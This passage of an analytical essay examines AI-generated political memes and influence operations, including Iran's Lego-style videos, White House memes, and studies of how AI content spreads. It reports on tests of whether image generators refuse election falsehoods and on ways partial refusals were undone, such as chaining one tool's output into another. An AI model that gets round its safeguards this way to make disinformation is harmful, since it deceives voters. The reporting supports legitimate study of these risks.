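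Using AI openly can also damage the user's reputation. *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an advertisement in which Andrew Cuomo, then a candidate for mayor of New York, appeared in obviously AI-generated scenes driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. His rival Zohran Mamdani mocked it, replying that a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one.

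A fake also has to fit what people already know. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, needed no technical test to recognise a fake video of an American politician supporting a Taiwanese party, because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry and the major newspapers would have covered it. Daepp and colleagues think this helps explain why propagandists mostly used deceptive deepfakes when people were unsure what was happening, such as during a border clash or the media blackout before an election.

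Memes need to fit the local context more than they need to be plausible. A meme can work even if its scene is implausible, such as a cartoon rabbit staying up all night, but it fails if viewers don't recognise the reference. Local reviewers can solve that problem. AI also lets a content farm try many versions and keep whichever gets a response, so the farm can learn what suits an audience without understanding why.

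A fee of $1 a month seems to have reduced misuse of ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. Daepp and colleagues report that Indian fact-checkers noticed fewer voice clones made with the software after the company introduced the fee. The amount was too small to matter to a political campaign, and Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment accounts, which tied users to their real identities. That explanation fits the fear of prosecution that creators described, but the evidence is only the fact-checkers' impression. Some casual users may have disliked entering a card number, and others may have moved to a free tool.

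If the explanation is right, having to identify themselves could deter people who would be willing to pay the price. It would also create a record of who made which political joke, which Daepp and colleagues warn a government could use to suppress speech. They recommend strict legal and technical limits on who can see these records.

### Do image generators refuse political falsehoods?

The companies that run image generators can block requests, alter them or suspend users. Daepp and colleagues saw signs that these controls affect ordinary people. During a recent border conflict in India, AI images circulating online showed at most cartoon blood, which is consistent with the generators' rules against violent pictures.

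Tests with political falsehoods had less reassuring results. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts on each of four popular tools, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, for its report *Fake Image Factories*. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests.

*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, December 2025) describes a test of Nano Banana Pro by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. NewsGuard chose 30 false claims that had recently spread online, on subjects from vaccines to Russian influence operations. The tool made a convincing picture for every claim on the first attempt. In three cases it also added details that made the picture more credible. When asked for a television report with a false story about Israel, it included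 a real presenter whom the prompt had not mentioned.

The two tests used different prompts, and the later one covered a single product, so their results do not show that safeguards collapsed between 2024 and 2025. But rules on public figures became looser in some products. Midjourney blocked pictures of Biden and Trump before the 2024 election, while Nano Banana Pro produced public figures in all nine tests that asked for them.

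The Brennan Center offers a better comparison over time, having run the same image prompts in spring 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both rounds. In the first, every tool produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. The same study found that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections in writing. Companies had evidently thought about election falsehoods but guarded against them much better in text than in images.

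By October, Meta AI would generate a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to generate in April, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six image generators.

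That company was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now consistently answered the prompts about election fraud with cartoons, where before it had sometimes made realistic fakes. This is a sensible defence against forged photographs, but it does little about memes, because meme-makers often want cartoons. The Indian consultants chose that style because it was safer and, in their view, just as persuasive.

Partial refusals were also easy to undo. When Ahmed and his colleagues asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters. They gave the picture to Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots. In the spring, one version of ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark labelling a government memo as fictional, while a faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this inconsistency by October.

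A chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of what it will do. According to Grok's response to the Brennan Center, its list of forbidden activities did not include election disinformation. Gemini's response to NewsGuard described safeguards against knowingly producing false information on matters of public interest, although Nano Banana Pro, its built-in image generator, had just illustrated all 30 false claims.

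It is less clear whether refusals weaken in other languages. Daepp and colleagues warn that safeguards can fail when the language or cultural context changes, but the recent image tests do not isolate the effect of language. The closest evidence is a test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, which asked four chatbots to make fake news posts with eight false claims, including that the German chancellor had resigned. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT imitated the German news programme *Tagesschau* and the newspaper *Bild*, but not the New York Times or the BBC. In one case it replied that it could not help, then made the picture anyway. Gemini also imitated the English-language outlets, though less convincingly.

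The difference depended on which outlet the chatbot had to imitate. This suggests that a company may protect well-known American and British brands better than others, but it does not show that a request in German is more likely to succeed than the same request in English. Sommerhalder (2026), in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT*, reported a similar problem with fake posts attributed to Swiss media, and ChatGPT again performed worst.

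Another NewsGuard audit compared seven languages, but it tested answers to questions about the news. According to the Social Science Research Council, the failure rates for ten chatbots ranged from 55% in Russian to about 34% in French, with English in the middle at 43%. The audit counted both false answers and missing answers as failures, so it cannot show in which languages the chatbots refuse less.

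Rules against propaganda campaigns face a different difficulty, because a single request may not reveal a campaign. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids using its products to make campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, including images and video, but allows campaigns to use them for translation and everyday writing. The distinction is reasonable, but a request to translate one caption looks much the same whether it is a campaign's only caption or one of two hundred, so the company would have to recognise the pattern across many requests, and perhaps across many accounts.

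A provider can at least look for such patterns when the model runs on its own computers. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write fabricated news stories under the names of invented journalists. With open-weight models, no provider sees the requests. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that fairly small models on ordinary consumer hardware could write political messages in a consistent voice and grade the results. The study covered only text, but providers can't supervise the use of open-weight image models either. Technologists in India told Daepp and colleagues that they already ran their own models to avoid restrictions. Safeguards therefore mostly restrain people who lack the skill or motivation to run their own models.

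### Does cheaper production matter?

Many people assume that cheaper propaganda will be more effective. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In a survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

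The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, and separately the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, have argued that production was never the main obstacle. People who want false stories that support their side can already find more than they have time to read, so another thousand will mostly compete with the existing ones. Getting an audience is also harder than making a post. Platforms limit the size of groups and try to detect automated accounts, and most posts reach almost nobody. On this view, lowering the cost of a meme from $50 to 50 cents does little to help propagandists.

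The 2024 US election gave this argument some support. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the social scientist Herbert Chang said that traditional formats were still more effective, and that accounts with large followings on platforms like Instagram used AI less. Habits may have changed since, as the tools have improved and politicians have begun to use them openly.

Daepp and colleagues reply that skilled or well-funded propagandists can get around the obstacles. They can pay influencers to post, rent or buy the audience of a content farm, and send messages directly through encrypted apps. The team found little sign that technical limits or production costs had deterred these propagandists. In their account, political deepfakes were rare in 2024 because creators feared prosecution and disgrace, and because a fake that contradicts what people know is unlikely to work.

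They compare politicians' consultants with the makers of sexual deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements, who use similar tools and face similar barriers to distribution, but whose content spreads widely in both Taiwan and India. The makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or rarely enforced, and fraudsters are already committing a crime, so both have less to fear from using AI than a politician's consultant does.

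The comparison is good evidence against the idea that technical barriers kept political deepfakes rare, but weaker evidence against the argument about demand. A fraudster can profit from a few victims among a million viewers, and people who want sexual deepfakes go looking for them. A political campaign usually has to influence many people who aren't looking for its message. Getting around the distribution barrier also costs money, as the estimate for ten cultures illustrates, so the two sides disagree less about distribution than they first appear to.

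The argument about demand applies best to propaganda that people choose to consume because it confirms what they already think. It is weaker when the purpose is to bury a subject under a flood of posts, as the Taiwanese defenders described, because that can succeed even if nobody wants to read the posts. The argument may also be weaker for small language communities. Americans have had plenty of partisan memes for years, but a foreign propagandist may never have thought it worthwhile to hire someone who could write good ones in Burmese. Cheap adaptation could add something new in such places, but only if the tools work well enough in the language.

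## Who has used AI-made memes as propaganda, and how did they fit them to an audience?

In the best-known case so far, a Persian-speaking team in Tehran called Explosive Media used AI to reach Americans with Lego-style videos. Alfano and Klincewicz discussed videos of this kind in April 2026.

Its history allows a rough comparison of its audience before and after it switched to AI videos. *Explosive Media*, a report by RRM Canada, the Canadian government unit that tracks foreign information campaigns, traces the outlet's Telegram and Instagram accounts to June 2025. The outlet first posted one-minute Farsi videos, with human presenters, about that month's 12-day war with Israel, and few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, about a week into the war between the United States and Iran, it began posting English-language AI videos in which Lego-like figures acted out the news. These videos,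 many with rap soundtracks, quickly drew large audiences. The outlet then opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Bluesky, Spotify and several other services.

This doesn't prove that cultural adaptation caused the growth. The language, format, music and subject all changed at once, and far more people understand English than Farsi. Russian and Iranian state-controlled accounts also promoted the first Lego video on X within 12 hours of its release, according to RRM Canada.

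### What Explosive Media borrowed

Some of the borrowed material is familiar almost everywhere. A spokesman who calls himself "Mr Explosive" told the BBC that the team uses Lego because "it is a world language", according to Newswav's *Lego Iran war video creator speaks out after trolling Trump*. To Vima's *How Iran is gaining ground in the information war* describes another Lego-style clip that parodies *Pirates of the Caribbean*, with Trump as a buccaneer whose ships sink in the Strait of Hormuz. Toys and Hollywood films reduce the risk that a foreign audience will miss the reference. Zhao and colleagues' pipeline similarly used American cartoon characters that Chinese viewers already knew.

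Other references are specifically American. The videos often refer to the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and one changes "Make America Great Again" to "Make Israel Great Again". RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, describes tiny Lego coffins draped in the Stars and Stripes. The videos draw on disputes and fears that Americans had before the war, so the team did not first have to interest them in Iranian politics.

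A video from late March 2026 combined Iranian and American grievances. It showed missiles dedicated to victims of the United States, including Native Americans, survivors of the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship shot down in 1988. Many Americans know little about the flight, but the video listed it alongside wrongs they are more likely to recognise. This is close to transcreation, because the Iranian complaint stays the same while the American examples show viewers how to feel about it.

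The team kept some of its own culture in the animations. It told Al Jazeera that the green and red follow Shia tradition, in which green stands for Husayn ibn Ali's struggle for justice and red for the oppressor. Americans who don't recognize this symbolism can still understand a video in which Trump loses.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told RTÉ that such content would have taken at least weeks to produce only a few years ago. AI therefore let the team comment on the war while each event was still news. The public accounts are consistent with a small group of people who knew American politics well and used AI to make the pictures and music. There is no sign that the idea of referring to the Epstein files or Abu Ghraib came from a model.

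The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which RRM Canada cites, credits the videos' success to humour and to their appeal to people with little interest in politics. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from observing popular videos, and nobody tested it by releasing the same message without the jokes.

### Who pays for the videos?

Explosive Media calls itself independent and has asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The best evidence that it is not fully independent is Mr Explosive's admission to the BBC that the Iranian government commissions videos from the team. He described the government as a customer. His admission is more persuasive than the denials because it undermines the group's usual account of itself.

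RRM Canada offers separate evidence, mostly about one man who presents more than 20 of the group's Farsi videos, the earliest from June 2025. A man who strongly resembles him is listed on Instagram as a collaborator on one of the Lego-style videos, and Instagram requires collaborators to approve such listings. In 2024 he belonged to the social media team of Saeed Jalili, then a presidential candidate. A year later he appeared on one of Jalili's Telegram accounts and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media.

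Jalili is a senior official who represents Iran's supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council. A link to him would not show that he or the council directs the videos. RRM Canada reports a direct link between the videos and the Iranian state, but calls the outlet's link to Jalili only "likely". The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* instead connects the outlet with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a different part of the state.

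The group has since gone back to claiming independence. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language report, covers an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published on 30 November. In it, Mr Explosive said that the government does not run the group and that the group earns money by selling and licensing its music. He also claimed that a member of the US military gives it part of his monthly pay. The group could earn income from both music sales and government commissions. The evidence supports calling Explosive Media a state contractor with political connections, but it is too weak to show that officials approve each video.

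### How many people watched?

People often repeat very large numbers for the Lego videos, but several of these figures count something else.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million | RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos in March 2026; called "views" in one place and "users" in another |
| 200 million | RRM Canada | Its estimate of the people who saw at least one of the videos that month |
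| 145 million | Cyabra | Views of a wider campaign on four platforms, including deepfakes and invented war footage |
| More than 1 billion | ISD | Views of posts from two pro-Iranian networks on X during the first month of the war |

The 83 million figure probably counts views rather than users, since RRM Canada's graphs are labelled as total views. If the average viewer watched four of the videos, that would mean about 21 million people. RRM Canada argues that the true audience was larger because platforms often removed the videos, and its chart by platform covers only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, not X. But it doesn't explain how it got from 83 million to 200 million people, so the larger figure deserves less weight.

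*How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, by Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, describes a coordinated campaign that gained 145 million views in less than two weeks. Cyabra judged 19% of the accounts it analysed to be inauthentic. Some reports on the war have attributed the 145 million views to the Lego videos, but Cyabra describes deepfakes and fabricated footage.

The figure of a billion views comes from *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation. ISD counted views of posts from two networks that shared false, misleading and AI-generated material about the war. RRM Canada cites the figure for Iran's "broader AI-driven operations", a looser description than ISD's, since some of the misleading posts may not have involved AI. Neither ISD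 nor RRM Canada gives it as a count of Explosive Media's audience.

A single post can still reach a very large audience. Iranian embassies post AI memes under their own names, and the one in Tajikistan animated an image of Jesus from Trump's Truth Social account so that Jesus struck Trump and sent him into hell. The European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight site reports that the post got 23.4 million views in just over two days. The embassy did not need a false identity or a new image, since Trump had already posted the picture and his quarrel with the pope provided the occasion.

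RRM Canada estimates that accounts in Russia or Iran produced only about 4 million of the 83 million views. It concludes that state media helped the first video but had little to do with its later spread. This is probably broadly right, because Western news outlets and ordinary users shared the videos widely. The British channel GB News, for example, drew many viewers by reposting one on TikTok, captioned as Iranian propaganda. But an account's location does not reliably reveal covert help. The Russian and Iranian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so such accounts would not appear as Russian or Iranian.

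### False scenes, threats and removals

Most of the Lego material is mockery, but some of it contains factual claims. One video shows Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American fighter jet, when in fact US special forces rescued the pilot. When the BBC raised this, Mr Explosive denied that the videos were inaccurate and said that only 13% of what Trump says is based on facts.

The pirate parody also shows something that did not happen, but few viewers would take it as a report about particular ships. The pilot, however, was a real person whose fate was in the news, and a viewer who knew only that the jet had crashed could easily believe the video's ending, even though it shows him as a toy. Another video reportedly refers to a strike that killed at least 175 people at an Iranian girls' school, so the same cartoon style can present both real and invented events.

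By July 2026 some of the toy animations had become menacing. The Jerusalem Post reports that they depicted threats against the American activist Laura Loomer and other supporters of Israel, and claimed that Iran's government was behind the death of Senator Lindsey Graham. The claim about Graham is serious, but it is also a boast that propagandists have an obvious motive to invent.

YouTube banned the group's channel in April. Prager (2026), in *Iran Blasts YouTube Ban on Lego Mockery Videos*, reports that its accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok were still operating at the time, and that Iran's Foreign Ministry accused YouTube of trying to "suppress the truth". The group told Al Jazeera that Google had cited the promotion of violence, but argued that Lego-style animation isn't inherently violent. Politico reported that the removal increased interest in the videos, and that one copy on YouTube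 reached two million views.

Users made the opposite complaint about Meta, accusing it of failing to recognise state-sponsored Iranian influence, according to *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board* (Combs, 2026). In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). Suspending networks of accounts can reduce coordinated promotion, but it doesn't stop ordinary users from reposting a video because they find it funny.

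The style is no longer good evidence of who made a video. RRM Canada found a growing number of imitators. In July, *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026), a report from the Israeli news site mako, identified one maker of pro-Iranian Lego videos as a former neonatal nurse from Milwaukee who calls himself a "Lego journalist". Any connection between him and Explosive Media is unclear. A platform that removed every such video as Iranian state content might also remove work by people with no link to the state.

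### Official memes from the US government

The American government has used AI memes mainly to address Americans. In March 2025 the White House account on X posted a drawing of a weeping woman in handcuffs, in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. The drawing was based on the arrest of a woman the government described as a previously deported drug trafficker. In June the Department of Homeland Security advertised a detention centre in the Florida Everglades with an AI picture of alligators wearing caps of the immigration agency ICE.

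The visual references suit Americans who spend a lot of time online. The Ghibli drawing appeared within days of a craze for using ChatGPT to turn photographs into Ghibli-style pictures. People who knew about the craze would see the government joining in, but others might see only a strangely pretty drawing of an arrest. Linvill told RTÉ that the official American memes continue a domestic political campaign, whereas Iran is trying to win over opinion around the world. The White House can therefore use jokes that please its supporters and annoy everyone else, since people who dislike the jokes may still share them in anger.

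In January 2026, the White House account posted an altered image that, unlike the other examples, looked like a photograph. Federal officers had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House version was altered to show Levy Armstrong crying. The Associated Press' *The White House vows 'the memes will continue,'* (2026) reports that, in response to criticism, deputy communications director Kaelan Dorr wrote on X that "the memes will continue", and another official mocked the critics.

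The two pictures of crying women show how little the word *meme* reveals about whether a picture is deceptive. The Ghibli picture was obviously a drawing, and the White House said the woman had wept when officers took her into custody. The Levy Armstrong picture looked real but added tears that were not in the original, so it misrepresented her behavior in a humiliating way. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, presumably to avoid criticism for manipulated media.

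Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who runs an influencer marketing company, defended the White House's approach. He said that people who are constantly online would recognise the picture as a meme at once. Grandparents might not, he said, but because it looked real, they would ask their children or grandchildren about it. On this account, older viewers' confusion helps the picture spread. Henry did not speak for the White House, so his remarks don't prove that its staff intended this, but they describe how the same image can be a joke to one group and false evidence to another within one country.

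The picture also came from the government, which gave people more reason to believe it than if an anonymous account had made the same alteration with the same software. Michael Spikes, who researches media literacy at Northwestern University, argued that people should be able to rely on the government for accurate information, and that such images erode this trust.

In September 2026, Trump shared a heavily edited photograph of himself with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to *Trump Edits Melania Out of Weird AI Photo* (Olmsted, 2026). The edit removed Trump's wife, Melania, but left in an aide. Unlike the alligators, the photograph had no evident joke to explain the change.

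### "All Eyes on Reasi"

In May 2024, tens of millions of Instagram users shared an AI-generated picture of a vast camp in which tents spelled out "All Eyes on Rafah". They were responding to an Israeli strike that had killed dozens of displaced Palestinians near Rafah, in Gaza. Instagram let users add the picture to their stories with a couple of taps.

On 9 June, gunmen fired on a bus carrying Hindu pilgrims in the Reasi district of Jammu and Kashmir. The bus fell into a gorge, and nine people died. Indian users soon adapted the slogan to "All Eyes on Reasi", and Daepp and colleagues gave the reworked image as an example of precision propaganda.

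The words needed very little change. Indians who had seen the Rafah picture would recognise "All Eyes on", and could tell from "Reasi" which victims the new version was about. The adaptation worked because it kept something people in India remembered, whereas the TransMeme system replaced a red envelope that Americans might not understand.

The new slogan could also rebuke celebrities and others who had posted about Gaza but not about an attack in India. Only someone who knew both the earlier image and the argument over who had shared it would notice the rebuke. Someone who adapts a meme for another audience can thus add a new political meaning while changing little of the original.

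The attack was real, and although the tents in the original picture were invented, its main message did not depend on anyone believing that a camp looked like that. The case therefore combines AI generation and cultural adaptation without obvious misinformation. Whether the picture was propaganda depends on who shared it and why. A party that used it to direct anger at its opponents would be making propaganda, while a person who posted it in grief might not be. Viewers could not tell from the file alone which use they were seeing.

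### Fake news before Moldova's election

Covert campaigns have used fake news more often than memes. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a pro-Russian operation called Matryoshka spread short videos that imitated reports from real news organisations. Many attacked President Maia Sandu and her party.

Some researchers call the same operation Overload, because its accounts also send the fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to verify them. This takes up the recipients' time, and a published correction can bring the story to people who hadn't seen it. The fakes imitate the logos, captions and presentation of outlets that viewers may trust. This takes some knowledge of the audience, but a different kind than a joke needs, since the forger can copy everything from a real broadcast.

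The technology nevertheless overlaps with that of meme generators. Reset Tech and Check First, two organisations that study online manipulation, concluded in 2025 that Matryoshka had made some of its pictures with Flux, and Zhao and colleagues' pipeline makes its pictures with a model from the same family. The two organisations' conclusion concerns Matryoshka's wider output, so it doesn't show that Flux produced the Moldovan videos.

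### The campaigns OpenAI stopped in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two campaigns that relied on borrowed credibility. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person the operators used to run a research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The researchers wrote much of the centre's published material themselves.

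In the campaign's most elaborate trick, the operators posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, and asked schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for fighting for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one of the events as a controversy at a school. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who said they supported Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes these events.

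This was careful cultural adaptation, although nobody made a meme. In Peru the story was about foreign extremism in a classroom, and in Poland it evoked a painful historical memory. A reporter who checked would have found that the school had held the event, but the deception was about who had asked for it.

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce forged leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that in some of the reports the operators exaggerated their success or took credit for other people's work, including an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. The story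 would work well as a meme, because it puts a complaint about a leader who preaches austerity into one ridiculous image, but it circulated as a factual claim.

OpenAI rated the campaign five on its six-point scale for how far an operation breaks into public discussion. It was the first campaign at that level the company had reported disrupting. The rating depended largely on the politician's response rather than audience size, so it can't be compared with the view counts for Explosive Media.

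The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, mostly about the war with the United States, in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and the pitches to editors, and to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the operators sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which would have been much harder a few years earlier. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but it is unknown how many of them read the articles.

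OpenAI's reports are an importantly limited source on memes because the company sees only what people do with its own products, and operators can make their pictures elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain. The operators used OpenAI's models for some of their content, but investigators found that they had made videos for YouTube with other companies' tools. Earlier bans had not stopped the operation, which OpenAI had already written about a year before.

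Covert campaigns sometimes use AI pictures. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese-origin campaign in which a probably fake account on X posted an AI-edited picture of a data centre. The operators also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI found no meaningful spread. The influencer's existing audience may have been more useful to the operators than the picture.

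### Open jokes and hidden sources

| Case | Was the maker open? | Main audience | What the content did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive Media | Used its own brand but played down state commissions | Foreign | Mostly mocked, with some false scenes |
| Iranian embassies | Yes | Foreign | Mocked |
| White House | Yes | Domestic | Mocked, and in one case falsified a photograph |
| "All Eyes on Reasi" | Many users shared it as their own view | Domestic | Drew attention to a real attack |
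| Matryoshka | No | Foreign | Imitated news reports |
| Dark Clark | No | Foreign | Forged documents and staged real events |
| Bogus Bylines | No | Foreign | Placed articles under false names |

The covert operators mostly wanted people to believe a report or trust an author, so they had to hide who they were. Few editors would knowingly accept an article on the war from an Iranian influence operation. A viewer can laugh at a Lego Trump without trusting the Iranian government, so an embassy loses little by posting the joke openly. The altered arrest photograph is an exception because the White House had its own credibility and did not need to borrow any.

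The pattern may partly reflect which campaigns come to light. Anyone can see an embassy's posts, while a successful covert meme campaign might look like many ordinary users sharing a joke. AI companies are also more likely to catch operators who use their chatbots for office work, as Dark Clark's operators did, than those who run an open-weight image model on their own computers. Reports on covert campaigns rarely mention memes, but that is weak evidence that covert operators rarely make them.

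Where the production process is known, people appear to have supplied the cultural knowledge. Explosive Media's staff knew which American quarrels to exploit, and Dark Clark hired researchers in Latin America. None of the campaigns is known to have used an automatic system to adapt one meme for many cultures, as Zhao and colleagues feared. The Lego format still crossed borders as memes usually do, because other people copied it. The Pakistani outlet Nukta, for example, made its own version before Iran and the United States held talks in Islamabad in April 2026.

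## How far do AI-made memes spread, and do they change minds?

The view counts for Explosive Media come from a few exceptional hits, so they cannot show whether AI helps an ordinary post spread. Two large studies, one on X and the other on Instagram, compared posts made with and without AI.

### Misleading posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts on X with helpful Community Notes, in more than 50 languages, from January 2023 to January 2025. Users write these notes to correct a post or add context, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters of differing views find it helpful. The researchers used Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to identify notes that referred to AI-generated content. They counted a post as AI-generated if at least one of its notes did so, which gave them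 6,024 AI posts, or 7.33% of the total.

On average, the AI posts spread further than the other misleading posts:

| | Raw difference | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (times X displayed the post) | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

The right-hand column comes from a statistical model that compares posts with similar topics, tone, media and believability, from accounts of similar age and size. Without these controls, the comparison partly reflects differences in what the posts contained. About 87% of the AI posts had a picture or video, compared with 70% of the others, and the AI posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment.

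Which column is more useful depends on the question. With the controls, the comparison is between an AI picture and another misleading picture, and the AI picture has a modest advantage. This leaves out the benefit of adding a picture to what would otherwise be plain text, which may be why someone who can't draw uses AI.

Together, the posts had more than 168 billion impressions, or about two million each, whereas most social media posts reach almost nobody. People seldom write and rate notes on posts that few have seen, so this is mainly a comparison among posts that had already spread widely. If most AI fakes went almost unseen, these data would not show it. The notes system could even have produced the gap by itself. If users ignore a silly AI picture until it becomes very popular but correct a false health claim early, the AI posts with notes would look more viral than AI posts in general.

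The method also depends on users noticing that a post is AI-made, because a fake that nobody recognised as AI-made either had no note or counted among the other posts. The 7.33% is therefore the share of these posts that users recognised as AI-made, which may be quite different from AI's share of all misinformation on X.

Gemma 3 rated 77% of the AI posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others. If the study missed the most convincing fakes, AI posts would look less believable than they are. The researchers had also told the model that every post was misleading, a warning that people scrolling through X usually don't get. Human coders mostly agreed with the ratings, but they only had to choose between a post the model had rated high and one it had rated low, which is easier than judging a single post.

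Across the whole collection, less believable posts got more likes and impressions, and satire did well on likes and reposts. Low believability may therefore not be a weakness in a meme. People can enjoy a ridiculous picture and share it without believing it, so a repost is poor evidence that a fake has deceived someone.

Drolsbach and colleagues included every kind of AI content, from cloned voices to altered video, and did not report on memes separately.

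### Memes on Instagram

The social scientist Herbert Chang told PolitiFact that traditional formats were still more effective in the 2024 US election. He has since published a study that separates memes from other AI pictures. *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 239,526 election-related images posted on Instagram between 5 April and 9 August 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify each image as a meme or not, and an OpenAI detection tool to classify it as synthetic or not. They use the term *generative memesis* for making a new picture with AI to share, instead of editing an existing template.

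About 10% of the images were memes, and AI had made about 15% of those, so only about one image in 65 was an AI meme. One showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, with a caption about preparing for the presidential debate.

Memes got more engagement than other election images, by 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much posts typically differ from the average). AI pictures that were not memes did worse than other images. For the combination, the researchers fitted a model of this form, separately for likes and comments:

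$$\log(\text{engagement}) = b_0 + b_1 F + b_2 M + b_3 A + b_4 (M \times A)$$

*F* is the account's number of followers, *M* is 1 for a meme and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 for an AI image and 0 otherwise. Compared with an ordinary picture, an ordinary meme gains *b₂* and an AI meme gains *b₂* + *b₃* + *b₄*. Chang and colleagues found that *b₃* was negative and *b₄* positive, and they call the result a "synergistic" increase in engagement.

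AI memes do better than ordinary ones only if *b₃* and *b₄* add up to more than zero, so a positive *b₄* is not enough. Suppose that *b₂* is 0.30 and *b₃* is −0.10. An ordinary meme then gains 0.30, while an AI meme gains 0.35 if *b₄* is 0.15 but only 0.25 if *b₄* is 0.05. The paper plots these quantities without giving their sizes in the text, and describes the boost as larger for likes in one place and for comments in another. Cautiously interpreted, the results suggest that AI is less of a handicap in a meme than in other pictures, and may help slightly.

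Two research assistants checked 500 images and found that the automatic labels were right about 85% to 92% of the time. Only about 5% of all the images counted as synthetic, so even an 8% error rate could make the comparison much less reliable.

These results are compatible with those from X because the two studies compared AI content with different things. AI posts on X did better than other misleading posts, while non-meme AI pictures on Instagram did worse than election images in general, which included news photographs of an assassination attempt and a change of candidate.

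Likes are also spread very unevenly. Among the 139 leading accounts in the Instagram study, memes got an average of 11,653 likes, but the median was 426. A few hits account for most of the likes, so even a prominent account can expect a typical meme to get far fewer than the average. A propagandist who can make many variants cheaply has more chances at a hit, although variants of one joke may all fail for the same reason.

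Chang and colleagues conclude that Democratic supporters tended to use AI to praise their own side and Republican supporters to attack the other. The share of posts that used AI was 16% for those supporting Democrats and 14% for those attacking Republicans, compared with 11% for those supporting Republicans and 15.5% for those attacking Democrats. But the difference on the Democratic side is only two percentage points, and the researchers sorted posts by their message, so an attack on Biden over the war in Gaza could have come from the left. War was one of the topics that drew the most likes.

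Collection ended as Meta was closing the tool that supplied the data, so the data don't cover the last three months of the campaign, including the AI cat pictures that accompanied the false claim that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets.

### Do political memes persuade people?

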